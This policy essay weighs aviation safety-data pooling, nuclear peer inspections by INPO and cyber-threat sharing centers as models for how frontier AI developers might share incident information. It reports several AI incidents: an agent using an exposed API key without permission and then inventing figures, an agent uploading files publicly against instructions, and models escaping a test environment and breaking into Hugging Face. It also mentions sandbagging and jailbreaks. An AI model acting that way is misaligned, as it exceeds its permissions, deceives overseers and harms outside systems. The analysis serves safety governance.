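On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He cited the airline industry as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Airlines do show that competitors can pool safety data for nearly two decades. Lehane's view of antitrust is also plausible for incident reports. An airline can't work out a rival's fares from its terrain warnings, and a developer would learn little about a rival's prices from a report that an AI agent had misused a password. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

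Near-miss reports about agents look like the easiest part of ASIAS to copy. The day after Lehane spoke, OpenAI published reports of six such incidents. In one, a model was answering a question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and used it without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made some up, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Another developer could search its own logs for the same behavior.

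OpenAI will now report incidents even if they harmed nobody, at every stage from development to public use, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). That could include many near misses that the California and New York reporting laws leave out. A confidential intermediary could collect details that a company wouldn't want to publish, such as how an agent got around a particular safeguard.

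The airlines built ASIAS with the FAA, which can fine them or ground their aircraft, so its promise not to punish matters to them. A law written for the purpose also lets the FAA protect what airlines submit. No US agency has comparable powers over frontier AI developers. A private organization could promise to keep a developer's report confidential, but it couldn't stop a state attorney general from demanding the report and using it against the developer.

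The small number of developers is another obstacle, because it makes reports easy to trace even without the developer's name. The holder could leave out identifying details, such as the tools an agent used, but other developers may need them to check whether their own agents could do the same thing.

### What a holder for AI incidents would have to standardize

Airlines all measure altitude in feet and can all count flights, but AI developers have no such common unit. In April 2026, several OpenAI agents were working together on a task they were supposed to complete using only local files. One of them uploaded files to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. One developer might count this as a single incident, while another might count every file or every agent that opened the link.

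A holder would therefore have to start by defining an event, which could be something narrow, such as an agent taking an action that its instructions or permissions ruled out. It would also need to know how often agents had the opportunity to do this. OpenAI found 27 task summaries in which a model had inserted unrelated instructions, but 27 out of a thousand would be far more worrying than 27 out of ten million.

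Even a rate can mislead if developers don't monitor their agents equally well. Suppose developer A reports 30 unauthorized actions in a million runs, and developer B reports 12 in 100,000. A's rate appears to be 3 per 100,000, a quarter of B's. But if A's monitors checked only a tenth of its runs and B's checked all of them, A's rate among checked runs is 30 per 100,000, two and a half times B's. A's reported rate could also be lower because its monitors missed more unauthorized actions in the runs they checked.

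A record would need roughly the following parts:

| Part of the record | Airline flight | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A terrain warning sounds | The agent takes a forbidden action |
| Number of opportunities | Flights | Runs, with an agreed definition of a run |
| Coverage | Share of flights with usable recorder data | Share of runs that monitors checked, and how many known violations they catch |
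| Context | Aircraft type, airport, weather | Development or public use, tools, internet access |
| Details to remove | Crew, airline, tail number | Staff, developer, model and project names |

Detection would be the hardest part to standardize. Developers can keep a complete log of an agent's actions, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Software can compare an altitude with a fixed limit, but someone has to judge whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. The holder could give every developer the same set of sample logs and compare their classifications. It could also run one classifier on all the reports it receives, as MITRE did with crew reports.

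MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 to collect reports of AI incidents from organizations and pass protected, anonymized versions to a community of contributors. The program covers AI systems already in use and grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against them, so it is more like a cyber-threat exchange than a collection of near misses from unreleased models. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, relies largely on news reports and so misses most of what happens inside AI developers.

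OpenAI said in September 2026 that there was no industry-wide standard for disclosing such incidents. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

Even a well-standardized incident database would do little to show whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. ASIAS uses its data only to find hazards that affect the wider system, and airlines might share less if it also checked whether each of them followed its own manual. The database's operator also couldn't tell from the records it received whether a log was missing, so someone would have to visit the developer to check.

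## Confidential plant inspections by peers in the nuclear industry

Since about 1981, American nuclear operators have let engineers from other power companies inspect their plants. The visitors observe and talk to workers, so they can notice problems missing from the plant's records. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit, runs these inspections and keeps the results confidential.

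Power companies founded INPO in December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had told them to set and police their own safety standards. Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes an inspection in detail.

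INPO has no legal powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants, checks that they obey federal rules and can shut them down. INPO's members help write its standards, which go beyond those rules. All 22 companies licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant belong to INPO, according to a chapter that INPO wrote in January 2025 for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The members' chief executives sit on INPO's board, and dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million.

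### Inside an evaluation

When the oil spill commission studied INPO's inspections, a full evaluation took five to six weeks and involved a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they were inspecting.

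The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and then two weeks on site. Suppose the data showed that one pump had failed three times in a year. An inspector who maintained similar pumps elsewhere could watch the crew service it and ask what they did when a part didn't fit. The inspector might learn that the crew skipped a step because the written procedure was out of date, although the plant's records showed the step as completed.

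Inspectors also watch the control room crew handle a simulated emergency, and they learn more from this than from a training certificate. They look at how managers respond to problems and whether earlier repairs worked. Afterward the team writes a report and briefs the company's chief executive, sometimes adding hunches about how the plant's performance may change. The plant must say how it will fix each problem, and INPO follows up. INPO also shares useful lessons with other members without naming the plant.

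INPO has made the process lighter for good performers since 2021. Full reviews by 18 to 25 people now alternate with smaller visits by a core team of four, about two years apart. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor operating data that plants send every month. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

### Grades and insurance premiums

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated the plants that got a 1 and didn't mention the others' grades.

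These meetings pressured executives, but they also helped weak plants, because other companies could offer to lend them staff. If a company still doesn't act, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

Suspension would be serious because a company could lose its insurance. The NRC requires plant owners to insure against damage to their property, and they do so through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own. NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with top INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that none had ever tried. In practice, NEIL's board would probably consider ending the company's coverage.

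More than two years of private pressure from INPO failed to fix serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. Philadelphia Electric then proposed a recovery plan, but a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

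### Who may read the reports

INPO's members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. NEIL also sees the results, though accounts differ on how. INPO says its members have authorized it to give NEIL copies of the reports, while the oil spill commission wrote that NEIL could look at the grades in INPO's office but got no copies.

The NRC permanently stations inspectors at each plant. In 1990 it told them to read every INPO report on their plant, but not to copy it, keep it or use it as a basis for regulatory action, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. By keeping no copies, the NRC also had less to release under freedom-of-information law.

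INPO has since described a somewhat wider exchange, in which the NRC gets some general documents and operating data, and its staff can watch an evaluation if the plant's owner agrees. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the owner first and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the owner doesn't report it. This duty keeps secrecy from hiding violations, but it doesn't cover poor practices that are legal.

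GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years where the NRC had planned a public notice about a safety problem but dropped it because INPO had already warned the industry. One notice would have described incorrectly set relief valves at three plants. Much of the underlying information was public in the plants' reports to the NRC, but the public didn't learn that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already sent a warning.

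### Critical Mass v. NRC

INPO also writes reports analyzing equipment failures and other events at nuclear plants, and sends them to its members and the NRC. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold commercial information that is "confidential", but it doesn't define the word. Courts in Washington had judged confidentiality by whether disclosure would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm.

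The group had a good argument under that test, because the NRC could order plant owners to hand over the information. The NRC's side worried that employees would be less candid with INPO if their comments could become public. After eight years, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Its decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the supplier wouldn't customarily release it to the public. INPO had sent the reports to all its members, but this didn't count as releasing them to the public.

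The group warned that an agency could now help an industry keep secrets by letting companies volunteer information that it could have required them to submit. It claimed that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO agreed to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the act doesn't require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, objected in her dissent that companies could make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. Her objection is especially strong for safety information, because companies with the worst records have the most reason to start such a custom.

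The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about grocery stores' food-stamp sales, the Court rejected the test of substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether that promise is necessary. INPO's reports would still qualify, and companies now have more protection for information they are required to provide. Since 2016, an agency can withhold information only if it also reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what this requires for business information.

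A frontier AI developer that voluntarily gave its peer review to a federal agency could therefore expect the review to be well protected from freedom-of-information requests, but not from a state attorney general's demand for the developer's own copy.

### What secrecy protects

INPO told GAO that publicity would make plant owners defensive and employees less open. Companies would then aim to meet the legal minimum instead of admitting where they fell short of a higher standard. This is a convincing reason to keep what a mechanic tells an inspector confidential, but a less convincing reason to withhold the plant's grade. Still, publishing the grade would give executives a reason to fight it instead of fixing the problem.

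Because of this secrecy, people who live near a plant can't find out whether its grade is a 1 or a 4. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for examining some plants with too little rigor and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Employees on loan from other plants also have a conflict of interest, because their own plants may be inspected next.

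### Evidence on performance

American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president gave the oil spill commission in August 2010. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. By the end of 2024, the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, though automatic shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024.

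These figures come from INPO, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there were no plants without peer inspection to compare against. Some poor performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry average. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report from the industry's lobby group, also credits the NRC's decision to concentrate on the most serious risks.

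Peer inspections can also miss major problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid from the reactor's cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. INPO began special inspections for such leaks in 2003.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies accepted INPO's authority. An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry, so every company had a stake in how the others were run. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees argued that INPO turned the companies into a community with its own standards, in which executives cared what their peers thought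 of them. He also thought INPO depended on having the NRC in the background, and the Peach Bottom case fits this view.

The Price-Anderson Act also gives companies a financial reason to care about each other's safety. If an accident's damages exceed the responsible plant's liability insurance, the owners of all other reactors must also contribute, and each could owe more than $150 million per reactor.

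### When nuclear plants began to compete

For most of INPO's first two decades, its members were regional monopolies, so a company in Illinois wouldn't lose customers if an engineer from Georgia learned a better way to service pumps at its plant. In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that sold power in those markets bought almost half of the country's reactors.

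INPO's inspections continued, and INPO wrote in 2025 that plant operators still valued sharing safety information, even where they competed. INPO treats power market data as private. The date of a refueling shutdown, for example, could help a competitor predict when electricity will be expensive.

The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that competition and mergers had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mostly through shorter shutdowns. The profit motive may therefore explain some of the improvement that INPO cites. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed owners and improved on some measures. Neither study tested whether employees became less candid with inspectors.

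This experience suggests that peer inspection can continue despite some competition, but nuclear plants compete only mildly. Electricity is the same whoever produces it, and a nuclear plant can usually sell all it makes at the market price. A plant that learns from a competitor may earn more without taking that competitor's customers.

### Peer inspection across borders

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended this kind of inspection to other countries. Nuclear companies founded WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centers, and that center's members include companies in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The full reviews of American plants are now also WANO reviews, and both organizations use the same criteria.

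Through WANO, engineers can inspect each other's plants even when their governments are rivals. But Chinese and American plants don't compete for customers. Governments can also restrict the exchange. INPO says that US export controls have reduced what it shares with WANO in recent years. INPO's rules for dealing with a plant that won't improve apply to foreign members of its center only because those members volunteer to follow them.

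Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, belonged to WANO when a tsunami struck the plant in 2011. WANO's reviews focused more on how staff ran a plant than on whether its design could withstand a flood. WANO later added emergency planning and some design questions to its reviews, and asked for each plant to be reviewed at least every four years instead of every six.

### How far the model fits frontier AI developers

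Nuclear inspections were easiest when the visitors' employers didn't compete with the host, but frontier AI developers compete with each other. Suppose an engineer from developer B visits developer A and sees that A monitors its models cheaply by having a small model check everything and pass only doubtful cases to a larger one. B could copy the method, cut its costs and lower its prices. Many of A's customers could switch to B within days.

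The oil spill commission expected a similar difficulty in offshore drilling, where companies' technology varies more than in nuclear power. Michael Bromwich, then the US offshore drilling regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that revealed confidential technology to competitors. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but its members hire accredited audit firms instead of having rivals' engineers inspect them. The center is part of the American Petroleum Institute, the lobby group that the commission had said should not run such a body.

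INPO's long staff loans could reduce the problem for AI developers. An engineer who spends two years with a neutral organization can't immediately use what they learn there at their old company. But like members of a clean team, they would need a cooling-off period and could lose touch with current work.

The NRC can shut down a plant and the FAA can ground an airline, but no US regulator has equivalent power over frontier developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but this wouldn't stop the company from training models or selling them elsewhere. A developer could therefore ignore a bad peer review with less risk than a nuclear operator could.

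AI developers share some of the risk that nuclear companies face from each other's accidents. If one developer's model caused a catastrophe, governments might restrict all of them. But after a smaller failure, competitors might gain that developer's customers, which neighboring utilities could not do after Three Mile Island. Developers also have no duty to help pay for each other's accidents.

Developers could create some of the missing pressure by setting up a mutual insurer that read the peer reviews and charged more for poor safety practices. The insurer would find it hard to set premiums, because nobody has good data on how often AI models cause serious harm or how much that harm might cost. A rich developer could also go without insurance unless the law required it.

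Some of INPO's inspection methods, if used at an AI developer, would reveal little about how it trains its models. For example, visitors from a competitor could watch a drill in which staff receive a false alert that a model is trying to copy itself to an outside server. They would see who had the authority to stop the model, how long stopping it took, and whether anyone hesitated because a product launch was near.

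## Information-sharing centers for cyber threats

Banks warn each other about cyberattacks through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The center collects the technical details of an attack from one member and passes them to the others, so no member has to let a competitor into its offices. A warning is of little use unless it arrives within hours, whereas an inspection like INPO's takes weeks.

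In May 1998, President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged companies that run essential services such as banking, electricity and telecommunications to set up centers for sharing information about threats. Financial companies opened theirs, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), in 1999. The nonprofit now has several thousand members, including banks, insurers and payment companies, in more than 70 countries. Members pay dues according to their size.

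### From the first bank to the others

Suppose a bank employee opens a fake invoice attached to an email, and a malicious program starts sending data from the employee's computer to an unfamiliar web address. The bank's security team disconnects the computer and records the web address, the email's subject line and the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that identifies the file. Security staff call such clues indicators, because finding one on another computer suggests that the same attackers have been there.

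The team enters the indicators on FS-ISAC's member website. It leaves out the names of the employee and any customers, and it can submit the report anonymously. An FS-ISAC analyst checks that the web address belongs to attackers, because banks would disrupt their own business if they blocked a supplier's website by mistake. The analyst also looks for similar reports, judges how serious the threat is and sends out an alert.

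By lunchtime, a bank in Texas has loaded the alert into its security software, which blocks the address and searches the past month's records. Two of the bank's computers had contacted the address on Friday without anyone noticing. The bank disconnects them and finds that the program also used a second address. It reports this to FS-ISAC, so the Ohio bank learns about an address it had missed.

The other members receive a list of things to block and look for. They don't find out why the Ohio bank's email filter let the invoice through, or whether its managers had ignored a warning about it.

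An alert also doesn't guarantee protection. In September 2012, attackers flooded the websites of Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase with traffic, and FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high" on September 19. The attackers still disrupted the websites of Wells Fargo, U.S. Bancorp and PNC the following week, probably because the banks couldn't yet absorb that much traffic.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

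A bank may want to warn other banks without revealing to attackers what it knows. If an alert becomes public, the attackers can switch to a new web address the same day. Senders therefore use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far recipients may pass information on. A British government agency devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, issued the current version in 2022.

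| Label | Who may receive the information | What the Ohio bank might label this way |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the meeting or conversation where the sender reveals it | The bank's name and the data it lost |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | How the bank detected the program |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | The web address, while police are watching it |
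| GREEN | Others in the same community, such as security teams at financial companies, but not the public | The program's fingerprint |
| CLEAR | Anyone | General advice about fake invoices |

The labels have no legal force of their own. FS-ISAC can discipline a member that breaks its rules, but a leak is hard to trace when thousands of companies have the same alert. Weak enforcement matters less here than it would for a trade secret, because most indicators lose their value once the attackers change their tools.

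### Antitrust and liability protection

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement to reassure companies that antitrust law shouldn't stop them from sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from prices, costs or output plans. They said they would judge exchanges under the rule of reason and thought properly designed ones were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But such guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

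Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a malicious address. The exemption doesn't cover price fixing or exchanges of customer lists and business plans. Sharing is voluntary, and companies that receive a warning have no duty to act on it, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

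The act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Federal and state agencies can't release shared information under disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that the act restricts how the government can use the information to enforce regulations, and that a company doesn't lose legal privilege by sharing it. The airlines needed similar protections before they would pool their flight data.

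### An act that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed the act for ten years. It has since lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding law in September 2026 extended it until December 11, so it was still in force at the start of December. If it lapses again, sharing can continue, but the protections won't cover anything new.

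The House of Representatives has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's version has no such extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

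It is unclear how much the lapses have hurt information sharing. In November, 35 business groups told Congress that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the act provides. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of cybersecurity companies, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. The alliance's members must contribute information to belong, so they would probably be among the last to stop sharing.

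### The government's indicator program

The best public figures on sharing come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free program that sends threat indicators directly between participants' computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs AIS. The department's inspector general tracked the program's use in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

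| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared items fell by more than 90% in 2022 because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 largely because one cybersecurity platform joined. The platform supplied more than 8 million of that year's 10.3 million items, including 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants.

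Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the act's protections were fully in force, so legal protection was evidently not enough to keep organizations in the program. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. But these numbers probably understate how many companies AIS reaches, because some participants are ISACs that can pass indicators on to their own members. They also don't measure what companies share with each other outside AIS.

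Other government reviewers have been more positive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credits the act with helping federal agencies and outside organizations share threat information. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by several agencies' inspectors general, concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. It is hard to tell how useful the shared information was. The DHS inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but the organizations that replied may have been the most satisfied.

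### Why companies withhold what they know

A company benefits from other members' warnings whether or not it sends any. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled this free-riding problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, companies that share information can each spend less on security, because the others' work partly replaces their own. But a company's sharing protects only the others, so it has an incentive to receive information without sharing any.

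A simplified example shows how sharing can break down. Suppose banks A and B each want the protection that $10 million of security work buys, and each finds the other's information as useful as its own. If each shares half of what it finds, each needs to spend only about $6.7 million, because 6.7 + 0.5 × 6.7 is about 10. If A stops sharing and B continues, B has to spend the full $10 million. A gets half the benefit of that work, so it needs to spend only $5 million, about $1.7 million less than when both shared. B has the same incentive to stop, and if both do, each has to spend $10 million.

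Gordon and his colleagues concluded that sharing arrangements need incentives to contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance makes contributions a condition of membership, much like Agri Stats' "give-to-get" policy. But a member can meet a quota by sending thousands of old web addresses. The simplified example leaves out some rewards for sharing. For instance, the Ohio bank learned about the second address only because it had reported the first.

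AIS's dependence on one contributor is what free-riding would look like, but some of the other participants may simply have had little to report.

### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

In July 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC to share warnings about AI-related security threats across critical industries. No such center appears to have opened by December 2026.

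The government has instead launched a clearinghouse for a narrower problem. Advanced AI models can find software flaws much faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste time on the same flaw. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in which AI developers and operators of essential services coordinate work on these flaws with the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. President Trump had required it in an executive order he signed in June.

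Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use. Gold Eagle is meant to confirm that the flaw is real and check whether anyone has already reported it. Engineers from government and industry then decide how urgent it is and work on a fix (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle notifies those affected through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. This process requires more secrecy than an ordinary ISAC alert, because criminals who learned about the flaw before the fix was ready could use it to attack the hospitals.

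The White House said in July that organizations were already using Gold Eagle but declined to name them. The water utilities' ISAC told its members about the launch two days later, in a notice labeled CLEAR. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that the system wasn't open to the public and that it was unclear how it would work. In September, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* still listed liability and confidentiality among the issues companies should consider before joining.

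Gold Eagle would add little to peer review even if it worked perfectly, because a developer can report a flaw in a hospital's software without revealing anything about its own safety practices.

### Incidents that a developer causes itself

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) suits the threats that AI developers face from outsiders. Criminals may try the same technique on several models, and spies may try to steal model weights from more than one company. The leading developers already have an agreement to share information about threats, and its supporters want clearer antitrust protection for AI companies.

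The 2015 act clearly covers only some of these threats. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. The act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison may have broken only those terms, so a developer that warned its rivals about the trick couldn't be sure the exemption applied.

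The case is more complicated when the attacker is a developer's own system. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward on July 21. For Hugging Face, this was an outside attack, and an ISAC could have circulated the web addresses involved within hours so that other companies could check whether the models had reached them too.

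OpenAI knew that it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test, and it could investigate how the models had escaped. A developer planning a similar test needed this information far more than a list of addresses. But OpenAI could share it only by revealing its own mistakes, whereas the Ohio bank could warn others about its attackers without explaining what its own staff had done wrong.

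Many other failures leave no address to block. An AI agent might look for passwords it doesn't need, or a model might hide its abilities during a test. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish." A useful warning would have to describe the agent's task and tools, and perhaps how the developer had trained it. Some of this could be a trade secret. The warning might also fall outside the 2015 act, which defines a threat as something that could lead to an unauthorized effort to harm an information system. A model that hides its abilities doesn't obviously fit that definition.

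More than 120 technology organizations have proposed a system for such cases, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the draft they published in August 2026. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and reviewers would examine everything from the model and its safeguards to the people supervising it. No single company could control the findings. SAFE is much closer to peer review than an ordinary ISAC, but under the draft companies would still choose what to report.

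Frontier AI developers would have good reasons to keep quiet. The two banks in the example lost nothing by sharing, but a developer that reports its own failure may face lawsuits and lose customers. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO in 2026 that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. Anonymity would also protect frontier developers less than it protects FS-ISAC's thousands of members.

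FS-ISAC's analyst can check whether a web address is malicious but can't discover a break-in that a bank has kept to itself. Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require many companies in critical industries to report their own serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Companies will send these reports to the government, not to their competitors. The final rule was still under White House review in November 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that it will take effect in early 2027.

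## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement and its legal cover

Frontier AI developers already have an exchange that resembles a very small ISAC, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about attacks on their models and dangerous abilities they find in them. The Forum had spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

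### What the members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. An example is a jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its safety training.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work, and indicators like those that banks exchange.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

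The first two categories are close to what banks send to FS-ISAC. The third goes further because it lets a developer tell competitors what its own model can do. Whether any member has done this for an unreleased model isn't public.

The Forum began by sharing low-risk information. Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious use, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. The members now have a confidential channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes it as "legal and technical infrastructure" that protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law. The document doesn't explain how the channel works, including whether the Forum's staff read every item or only pass items on, and whether senders can stay anonymous.

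### Nine permitted uses

A member that receives information may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Improve safety training, for example by generating data that closes a known gap |
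| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Improve safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attacks |
| Safety research | Advance research, including research that makes independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety |
| Monitoring | Detect unusual behavior, unauthorized access and misuse |
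| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Suppose developer A sends developer B 500 jailbreaks. B can try them on its own models, train the models to resist them and add them to its regular tests. B's sales staff can't use them to show customers how weak A's model is.

The limits are harder to police when the information is used for training. If A sends records of an agent breaking into a test network, B may use them to teach its model to recognize such attacks. The same records might also make B's model better at programming. The brief rules this out by permitting only "safety-specific" development, but A would be no more likely to notice a violation than the owner of a trade secret shared under an NDA.

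### Could one member judge another's safety practices?

Some of the nine uses come close to allowing it. Suppose B includes A's jailbreaks in a test that it runs on every leading model, and six weeks later A's public model still fails. This test is a safety evaluation, which the brief doesn't limit to a member's own models, although it does limit vulnerability assessments that way. B has therefore learned, probably within the rules, that A was slow to fix a problem it knew about.

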